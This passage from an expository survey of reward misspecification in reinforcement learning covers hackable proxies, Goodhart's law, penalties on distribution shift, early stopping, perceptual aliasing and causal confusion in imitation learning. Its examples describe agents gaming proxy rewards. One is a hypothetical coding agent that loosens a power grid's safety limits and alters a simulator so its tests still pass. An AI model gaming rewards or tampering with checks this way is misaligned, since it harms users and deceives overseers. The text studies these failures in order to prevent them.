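Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair, and each reward function is a direction in that space along which its return rises. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. For example, with two coordinates, suppose the true reward is (1, 1) and the proxy is (1, 0). A step that adds 0.1 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.2 from the second raises the proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 0.1.

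An agent that gives every action some probability can adjust its policy slightly in any direction the environment permits. Skalse and colleagues conclude that two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that a competent training algorithm won't settle on a bad one. This is because the set of policies within some small margin of the best proxy return still leaves room for small adjustments in every direction. The theorem also applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies.

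The result changes if the agent must choose from a finite list, because the list may not contain a policy in the harmful direction. As long as at least two policies on the list have different visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without tying them all. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually rotating the true reward until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. Useful simplifications are less common. In an environment with two states and two actions, the four deterministic policies can be listed in 24 orders, but only 12 of these can come from a reward function. For each of the 12, a designer can treat exactly one pair of policies as equal without making the reward trivial.

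A hackable proxy may never cause any trouble, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy is hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find it. In their example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing robot's reward hackable, though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. Their theorem means that a developer can't prove an imperfect proxy safe by comparing reward functions alone. Predicting harm requires knowing which policies optimisation is likely to produce.

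### Attributes that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which optimising an incomplete reward must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the designers want more of each. The proxy reward counts only J of them (J < L). All the attributes draw on limited resources, so raising one uses some up and lowering one frees some. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy as high as the resources allow.

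Their first theorem is that if the agent settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the agent wouldn't have finished optimising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses up more of this limit than the last. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

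For example, suppose every floor is zero and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The agent raises revenue and engagement equally by lowering diversity and well-being equally.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

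At first the proxy and true utility both rise, because giving up a point of diversity frees enough resources to gain more than a point of revenue. After (5, 5, 5, 5), it frees enough for less than a point, so true utility falls while the proxy keeps rising. As the proxy gains its last 0.14 points, true utility falls by almost 1.9.

The damage here is limited, since utility ends at 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for unlimited damage, where optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to any given level u or below, however low u is, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set (here, closed and bounded). Loosely, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible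 or worse than u.

A smaller invented example shows how the loss in utility depends on the floor. Two attributes, x and y, use 2ˣ + 2ʸ units of a resource, and 2 units are available. The designers' utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. The world starts at x = y = 0. With a floor of −5 for y, the agent raises x to 0.98 and utility falls to −4.02. With a floor of −10, x reaches 1.00 and utility falls to −9.00. The agent lowers y to its floor, however low that is, even though x can never exceed 1.

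An incomplete proxy can therefore reduce utility without limit only if an omitted attribute can become arbitrarily bad. This is more plausible for people's health than for the variety in a list of videos. If attributes cannot fall below zero, optimising an incomplete reward can even leave the designers better off. If the recommender's proxy counts three attributes instead of two, each of the three ends at 5.77 and utility ends at 17.3, which is below the possible 20 but above the starting 16. The two-attribute proxy would also help from a worse starting point. From (1, 1, 1, 1), where utility is 4, it would more than triple the designers' utility.

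The model also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy. But a platform that makes its users miserable may lose them and the advertising revenue they bring. In that case, the agent has a reason to protect users' well-being even though its reward omits it. The pacifist plane in Riverraid benefited from a similar overlap, because the steering skill that kept it alive also earned it points.

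Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion without assuming low floors. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, with diminishing returns for each. An evaluation covers only some of these qualities. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the designers want, which probably describes a language model better than pure proxy maximisation does. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never gives an unevaluated quality more effort than the best allocation would, and that the overall result is worse than under that allocation.

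Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between two equally important qualities, only one of which is evaluated, and each quality is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 50–50, for a total value of 14.1. An agent that gives the unevaluated quality half the weight of the other splits its effort 80–20 and achieves 13.4. An agent that gives it no weight splits its effort 100–0 and achieves 10. All of these are much better than no work, so an agent can reward hack in Wang and Huang's sense and still be useful.

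They also argue that the problem grows when agents use tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools give at least 210. An evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of these qualities. This assumes that each quality needs its own check, but a good test of the finished product may cover many at once.

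### Treating means as ends

A proxy can also go wrong by adding a reward for progress towards the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this in an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

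Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step, the best possible. Suppose the proxy gives 5 for the stepping stone instead of −1. Moving on then earns an average proxy reward of only 1.03 per step, because the agent spends so long waiting in the common state. Staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there and collects a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

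A reward of 5 is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, and at that ratio the agent gets stuck whenever ε is below 1/19. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about proxies that mix a state's reward with its value, which is the rewards an agent can expect to follow from that state. For any share of value in the mixture, however small, the agent ends up on the stepping stone if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

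Such mixtures arise easily when a system learns its reward from people's choices. In a common method, people choose between two short stretches of behaviour, and the system treats the chosen one as having more reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single steps by their long-term value, the system learns that value and treats it as the reward, even with unlimited data.

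An agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder could fail in a similar way. Patients make progress by resisting a compulsion for a minute and then for longer, so a reward learned from good therapists' transcripts might favour short periods of resistance. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

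This failure is likely in environments where the agent can't return to the goal often and can easily remain in a state that is valuable only as a route to something else. The proof covers only the three-state example. Rewarding progress isn't always a mistake, and Marklund and colleagues note that researchers have known since 1999 how to add such rewards without changing the ranking of policies.

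### Capable agents and catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers agents whose reward depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. It argues that if designers fix such a reward in advance and the agent is capable enough, the result tends to be catastrophic.

They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two points of comparison. The first is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designers' wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a reward unrelated to what anyone wants, and might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

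The main theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy must carry about the true reward:

information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the performance of an agent with an unrelated reward, and is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the possibility that this outcome might be unattainable, in which case the designers need others. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, they need about a million.

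If, on a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the figure for an unrelated reward is 0.001, and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That is a lot of information about preferences, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive total because they consider a coding agent whose outcomes are whole histories of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such history might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of them.

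Their theorem also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so an agent that learned that one blackout was bad would know nothing about a nearly identical one. They relax this by letting groups of outcomes share a reward, but argue that it helps little because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That may be true of groups of near-copies, but a broad rule such as "nobody gets hurt" covers very different outcomes, and an agent that can't reach one of them can probably reach another. A safe reward therefore needs less information the more human preferences follow such rules.

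The worry doesn't depend on the exact bound. In one illustration, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers can forbid this once they have thought of it, but they can't list every other strategy that a very capable agent might find and an incompetent one wouldn't.

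Limiting capability can therefore help. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law: even when a proxy carries very little information, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than the best uninformed policy. The theorem requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, so that there is something to choose between. It guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the designers may have written a different one.

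### When the proxy's errors matter

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether it holds depends partly on how the measure's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure, or proxy score, as the sum of the true goal and an error, and ask what happens to the goal as one selects options with ever higher scores. If huge errors are much more common than huge achievements, the top scores mostly reflect error. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are this common.

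Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped El-Mhamdi and Hoang's assumption that the error was unrelated to the goal. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for the proxy keeps improving the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are unrelated, options with a proxy score above 10 have an average goal value of a little over 8. The correlation between score and goal still shrinks towards zero among the highest-scoring options, so a weak correlation there does not prove harm.

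They also construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors occur where the goal is least achieved. Selecting for high proxy scores then drives achievement of the goal towards its minimum. With one choice of parameters, achievement averages 1 over all options but only about 0.0025 among those with a proxy score above 20. A proxy for honest work might behave like this if cheating earned the highest scores and cheats did no work.

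These models select from a fixed pool of options, which is simpler than training a policy, but they show that two proxies with similar average accuracy can respond to optimisation in opposite ways. A developer needs to know about rare, extreme errors, which ordinary testing is least likely to sample.

### Staying near familiar behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in behaviour they have already seen. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this to define reward hacking. The proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy produces less true reward than the base policy does.

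In Pan and colleagues' merging task, the car stopped on the slip road and stayed there. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so for them a high average speed usually means short journeys.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of the rewards that policy receives. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of the base policy, and is zero if they are the same. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is −0.25, so it no longer guarantees that the true reward will improve.

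This suggests training the agent on the proxy minus a penalty for straying from the base policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that some policy can achieve a positive limit. It also excludes policies that do things the base policy never does, and the developer has to estimate r without seeing the true reward.

Developers of language models already penalise a model for straying from a reference policy, but they usually measure this by comparing the probabilities of individual actions. Small differences in actions can add up. In an insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the agent visits takes this drift into account. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two penalties are equivalent.

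Laidlaw and colleagues tested both in five environments, including a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. In the insulin task, they used patient health as the true reward and a proxy that favoured lower costs, roughly the reverse of Pan and colleagues' setup. The table gives the median true reward with χ² penalties (higher is better).

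| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Equivalent | Not run |

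Without a penalty, optimising the proxy reward gave a lower true reward than the base policy in every environment, even though the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under the base policy. Training with the penalty on visits beat the base policy in all four environments where the researchers tried it. In the pandemic task, it recovered only a small part of the gain from training on the true reward, because the penalty kept the learned policy close to a mediocre base policy. The results also somewhat overstate the benefit to a developer who can't measure the true reward, because the researchers report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward.

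They prefer χ² to the more common KL divergence because it penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily. This matters when errors are heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a low true reward while incurring only a small KL penalty. In the experiments χ² often did better, but the best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on visited states. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes replacing the penalty with training for the worst case over every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

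### Stopping before the true reward falls

A developer can also let the agent optimise the proxy and stop training in time. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work out when to stop by treating each policy as a point given by its visit counts. The points for all available policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy. If the policy starts inside the solid and the proxy and true rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, both rise until the policy reaches the face, after which the true reward may fall.

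Suppose, in two dimensions, that the proxy reward increases fastest to the east, in the direction (1, 0), and the true reward increases fastest to the north-east, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Each unit of movement east raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.6. The policy then reaches a wall and slides south-east along it, in the direction (0.6, −0.8). Each unit of movement still raises the proxy by 0.6, but now lowers the true reward by 0.28.

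To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments with random true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the pattern evidently doesn't require a contrived reward. The percentage depends on how the researchers drew their rewards, however, and is weak evidence about any real system.

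Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, the angle is about 53 degrees and the proxy has length 1, so the threshold is 0.8. Training continues while the gain is 1 and stops at the wall, where the gain drops to 0.6.

The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it guards against every true reward within the angle. If the true reward in the example had been (0.6, −0.8), which is also 53 degrees from the proxy, sliding along the wall would have raised it by 1 per unit. The developer can't tell from the proxy alone which case applies. If the developer's limit on the angle is too low, training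 may continue into the harmful stretch. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, where these are available.

### Changing the reward along the way

Most of these arguments assume that the designers fix the proxy at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse what happens if they can revise it or switch the agent off at regular intervals. (They consider an agent that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged as well, which is an idealised form of a penalty on impact.)

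At each check, the designers calculate how much utility they would gain by spending a little more of the resource on each attribute, and they put the attributes with the largest gains into the proxy. In the recommender at (1, 1, 7, 7), a unit of resource spent on revenue or engagement adds 0.5 points of utility, compared with 0.07 for diversity or well-being. The proxy should therefore count revenue and engagement, as it did before. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four gains are 0.1, and no choice of two attributes would improve utility further. The designers switch the agent off there, with a utility of 20, the highest the resources allow.

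Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round of this procedure improves utility if the agent changes the world slowly enough between checks. The agent must also be efficient, meaning that it reduces an attribute the proxy omits only when that is needed to increase one the proxy includes. Without the efficiency condition, the agent could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The designers must also be able to intervene without the agent obstructing them.

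This requires less of the designers than a complete reward function does. They only need to compare the attributes in the current state, not anticipate every state the agent might reach. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* likewise proposes that agents keep learning what people want, by taking feedback as they act and asking about outcomes they are unsure of, but its theorems don't cover such agents.

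The designers still have to notice changes in the attributes that the proxy leaves out, which may be the hardest to measure. A team that monitored only revenue and engagement would see both keep improving from (5, 5, 5, 5) to the end of the run.

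## Missing state features: situations the agent cannot tell apart

An agent whose description of the world merges situations that call for different actions will act wrongly in some of them even if its reward is correct, as the puddle car showed. The car's decisions didn't affect one another, so the merging did harm only at puddles. In a task with many steps, the harm can spread to earlier situations, because an agent values each situation partly by what comes after it.

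### The robot that turned back

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, introduced the term perceptual aliasing for an overlap between real situations and an agent's descriptions of them. Their simulated robot picked up and placed coloured blocks. It tracked two markers, each pointing at a block, and received only 20 bits of information, mostly about those two blocks. Two different piles could therefore produce the same 20 bits, and one pile could produce several descriptions, depending on where the markers were.

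The robot earned a reward for picking up a green block, often after removing the blocks on top of it. If its viewing marker was on a blue block, the robot couldn't tell how many blocks still covered the green one.

Whitehead and Ballard explain the effect on learning with a simpler task, a row of seven positions numbered 0 to 6 with a goal at the right-hand end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 5,000, the discount rate is 0.8, and the best move is always to the right. The sensors can't distinguish position 2, which is five steps from the goal and has a value of 2,048, from position 5, which is two steps away and has a value of 4,000.

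Suppose the robot starts with the best policy, which is to keep moving right, and updates the value of each position from the value of the next one. The value of the merged position settles at about 2,688 and that of position 4 at about 2,150. At position 3, a robot that follows these values abandons the best policy and turns left, because the merged position looks better than position 4. It reaches position 2, moves right to position 3, and turns left again. Because it now rarely reaches position 5, the value of the merged position falls until moving right from position 3 looks better. The robot then reaches position 5 more often, the value rises, and the cycle starts again.

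The best move is the same in both positions that the robot's sensors cannot tell apart. An engineer who checked only whether the robot would ever need to act differently in the two positions would have approved the sensors.

The block-moving robot could tell ambiguous situations apart by moving its markers and looking again. Whitehead and Ballard let it look around before each action, and reset a view's value to zero whenever that value proved too high at the next step. A view that merges situations near the goal with situations far from it will eventually be overvalued, so the robot came to rely on views centred on the green block. After practising on 1,000 four-block piles, it failed on only about 10% of the hardest ones. The method requires a deterministic world, because random outcomes can make the value of even an unambiguous view seem too high.

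They then added up to 20 blocks to each pile. The robot's sensors couldn't tell stacks of four or more blocks apart, wherever it looked, but it did only slightly worse. The harm from aliasing can evidently be slight or severe.

### Two states and one missing bit

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, uses an example with just two states to show how badly an agent can fail when it cannot tell states apart. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. The two states look identical to the agent, but the correct action in one is the wrong action in the other.

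An agent that sees the state earns R at every step, for a total of R/(1 − γ). An agent that always takes the same action earns R once if it starts in the right state, then gets stuck in the other state and receives −R at every step after that, for a total of R − γR/(1 − γ). The two totals differ by 2γR/(1 − γ).

| Policy | Total discounted reward | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
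| Alternates the two actions, worst start | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Picks an action at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, best start | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

The loss grows without limit as R grows. This is partly a matter of units, since multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every loss by ten. The loss is always 2γ times the best possible total, whatever R is. With γ at 0.9, one missing bit lowers the agent's total from the best possible, 10, most of the way to the worst, −10.

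Choosing at random does better because the agent can't get stuck. It picks the right action half the time in either state, so its gains and losses cancel. This beats a constant action by R(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ), or 8 in the table. If γ is below 0.5, the constant action does better because the initial reward outweighs the discounted losses. But in a fully observed Markov decision process, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't use randomness.

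Alternating between the two actions does better still. If the first action is wrong, the agent stays put, so the other action is right on the next step, and every action after that is right too. But the agent has to remember its last action, and even then it can earn 2R less than an agent with full information. Random choice earns R/(1 − γ) less. Singh and colleagues conclude that designers can't assume a slightly less complete description will make performance only slightly worse.

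Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, describe a maze with the same difficulty. The agent senses only the walls around it, and two cells that look alike require opposite turns. Under any deterministic rule, the agent loops without ever reaching the reward, while choosing randomly between east and west eventually gets it there. They prove that the number of ambiguous observations and actions limits how much randomness an agent needs, whatever the reward is.

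When an agent can't tell states apart, its best action can be one that is wrong in every one of them. Suppose two states are equally likely and look the same. In each, the right action gives a reward of 10, the action that suits the other state gives −100, and a third action gives −1. An agent that could see the state would never choose the third action, but one that can't should always choose it, because guessing between the other two gives −45 on average.

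Aliasing can make it unclear what "best" means. With full information, one policy is best from every starting state. Singh and colleagues construct a problem in which making one action more likely in an ambiguous situation raises the value of a second situation and lowers the value of a third. No policy without memory is best for both, so the designers must decide how much each situation matters.

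### What the learned values are averages of

Q-learning is a widely used algorithm that estimates the value of an action from the immediate reward and the best estimated value at the next step. Singh and colleagues prove what it converges to under aliasing if the agent explores by a fixed rule that tries every action:

Q(x, a) = Σₛ P(s | x, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′)]

Here x is what the agent observes, s is the real state, and P(s | x, a) is how often in training the real state was s when the agent observed x and took action a. Each learned value is therefore an average over real states, weighted by these frequencies.

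With full information, Q-learning reaches the same values however the agent explores, as long as it tries every action in every state often enough. Under aliasing, the agent learns a single average for states it can't tell apart, weighted by how often it visits each, so the values depend on how it explores and where it trains. A car that can't detect pedestrians and trains where they are rare learns to always drive fast through puddles, which is wrong if its owner moves to a district where pedestrians are common. A car that could detect them would have learned separate values for empty and occupied pavements, and both would still be correct after the move.

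The second term in the formula causes another error by passing an average back to earlier situations that were unambiguous. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) illustrate this in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* with an agent that stands in front of one of two labelled doors. The left door leads to a treasure and the right door to a tiger. The agent can enter or switch to the other door. Once inside, it is in complete darkness and can never leave. The treasure room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the tiger's room gives none.

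With γ at 0.9, the treasure room is worth 10 and the tiger's room 0. Suppose the agent starts equally often at each door and in each room, and always enters. It then spends half its time in the dark with the treasure, so darkness is worth 5 on average. Entering by the left door is worth 9 and entering by the right door 0, but an algorithm that looks one step ahead values both at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because both doors lead to darkness. It values swapping from the right door to the left at only 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, though the true value is 8.1. An agent that acts on these values at the right door will therefore enter the tiger's room instead of swapping doors.

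The agent could read the label on the door, and in the dark no action makes any difference. Lambrechts and colleagues note that it needs only the current observation to act optimally. The missing fact that misleads it affects only how much reward will follow. Keeping a running average of whole returns, the simpler method that Sutton and Barto describe, avoids the error here because entering by the left door always leads to a return of 9 and entering by the right door always leads to 0.

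### When an omission is harmless

When a designer leaves a feature out of the state representation, all the states that differ only in that feature are merged. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise a classification they published in 2006. It lists five properties that merged states might share, from the strictest requirement to the loosest, along with whether standard algorithms still find the best policy under each.

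| What merged states have in common | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

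The colour of the houses meets the first requirement for a driving agent, because it affects neither the rewards nor what happens next. Walsh and colleagues give a subtler example, a grid world in which the agent can also change a colour setting, for a penalty that depends on the current colour. The setting fails the third requirement because it affects the value of changing it. But the best route never involves changing it, so the setting meets the fourth requirement and designers can drop it from the state.

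Positions 2 and 5 in the corridor and the two dark rooms meet only the last requirement. In both pairs, the merged states share a best action but differ in value, and one-step learning fails, though a method that compares whole policies by their total return may still succeed. The example of the pedestrian beside the puddle meets none of the five requirements, because the best action depends on whether anyone is there.

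All of these tests depend on which reward the designer uses. If the reward omits splashing, puddles with and without a pedestrian have the same rewards and transitions, so a state representation that leaves out pedestrians passes even the strictest test. A designer who uses a faulty reward to choose features may therefore remove one that the corrected reward would need.

### Memory and extra information during training

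An agent can often recover a missing feature from its own past. A robot in the corridor that remembers its last position can tell that it is in position 2 if it came from 1 or 3, and in position 5 if it came from 4 or 6. In other tasks the clue comes much earlier, as in Whitehead and Ballard's example of a bus driver who hears the bell and must remember it until the next stop.

In principle, the ideal memory is a belief, which is the probability of each real state given everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that acts on its belief lacks only the information that its observations never contained. But computing a belief requires a model of the world, and storing the raw history instead soon becomes impractical. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, there are about 2.6 quadrillion possible histories of 10 observations and the 9 actions between them. Engineers therefore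 give agents a compressed memory, such as the last few observations or a recurrent neural network, which updates a fixed-size set of numbers at each step.

Compression can bring the aliasing back. In *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, El Asri and Trischler (2019) trained recurrent networks on a small maze. Turning right at the start gives a reward of −0.5 and leads to a place where the best move gives 0.7. Turning left gives −0.7 and leads to a place where the best move gives 1. Turning left is therefore better, with a total reward of 0.3 rather than 0.2. The best move at both places is to turn right.

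The network received its exact location at every step, so its observations were complete. Even so, two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, failed to learn the better route in 14 and 10 of 50 runs, respectively. Both were trained with policy gradient, which learns action probabilities directly. In a failed run that El Asri and Trischler examined, the network's internal representations of the two places had become almost identical. When they changed the rewards so that the two places had different best moves, the failures fell to 0 for the LSTM and 4 for the GRU. Training the network only to pick the right action had done little to keep its representations of the two places distinct. Encouraging more exploration nearly eliminated the GRU's failures but helped the LSTM less reliably.

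Developers who train in a simulator can use another remedy, because the simulator contains the full state. Many algorithms train an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which estimates their values. The agent needs only the actor after training, so the critic can use information that won't be available then. According to Lambrechts and colleagues, such critics have contributed to successes in racing drones, controlling fusion plasma and playing the driving game *Gran Turismo*.

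They also prove an upper limit on the critic's error. For an ordinary critic, the limit is the sum of four terms, which account for limited training, the critic's simplified form, the mismatch between the situations it samples and those it looks ahead to, and aliasing. The aliasing term depends on how far the probabilities implied by the agent's memory differ from those implied by its full history. This term disappears for a critic that sees the full state. In the example with the doors, such a critic values the treasure room at 10 and the tiger's room at 0, so it correctly values the doors at 9 and 0.

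The proof covers critics with a simple linear form. When the critic uses the full state, its estimates vary with facts the actor can't see, which can make them harder to use for updating the actor. The actor also still has to choose actions based on its own limited description. In the two-state example without memory, even a perfect critic could only help the agent find the random policy, with a total of 0 instead of 10.

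### Features that leave no trace

Neither remedy works if the agent's observations carry no information about the missing feature. Suppose a new coin flip chose the state at every step of the two-state example. The agent would then average zero reward whether it repeated one action, chose at random, alternated or followed any other rule based on the past. An agent that could see the state would still earn R at every step.

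If pedestrians turn up independently, the puddle car is in this position and memory can't help it. A critic with access to the simulator would learn that driving fast is penalized only when someone is there, but the car couldn't act on the difference. In the ambulance example, even the critic would learn nothing about ambulances, because the simulator had none.

The designers have to know that something is missing before they can add a sensor, accept the action that is best on average, or choose a more cautious one. Finding such blind spots usually takes someone who sees more than the agent does.

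### More information, worse imitation

Adding a feature can also make an agent worse. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) studied agents that learn by copying an expert. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a model learns to predict the expert's actions from the expert's observations. They found that more information could lower the model's performance, both in standard control tasks and in realistic driving.

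*Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, explains the effect by contrasting a model that brakes when it detects a pedestrian with one that brakes when the car's brake indicator is already lit. Suppose the driver in the recordings brakes once every 400 frames, for 20 frames at a time, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A model that follows the light errs only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver 99.5% of the time. But when the model drives by itself, the light never comes on, so the model never brakes.

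The pedestrian was visible all along, so the model's description of the scene was complete. As in goal misgeneralisation, two rules fit the training data almost equally well and the model learned the wrong one. Covering the light would help, even though it removes information. If the driver could see the hazard but the camera could not, the model would be missing the feature it needs, and covering the light would leave it no way to tell when to brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes such a hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

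de Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes by intervention, either by letting the learner act and seeing what happens or by asking the expert. This can be expensive. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the complexity of their algorithm grows exponentially with the number of features.

The problem remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent forms, including driving models that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. The only general fix so far is to ask the expert for corrections while the learner acts, which takes a lot of the expert's time. Otherwise, each form has needed its own fix. Researchers disagree about the cause, and some think the confusion arises because a learner's own actions lead it into situations that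 the recordings don't cover. The same confusion can arise when a system learns a reward from people instead of copying their actions.

### What the doctors knew

Missing features are a harder problem when treatment policies are learned from hospital records, because the people who produced the records could see things the records leave out. For example, doctors notice how ill a patient looks and may act on it without writing it down.

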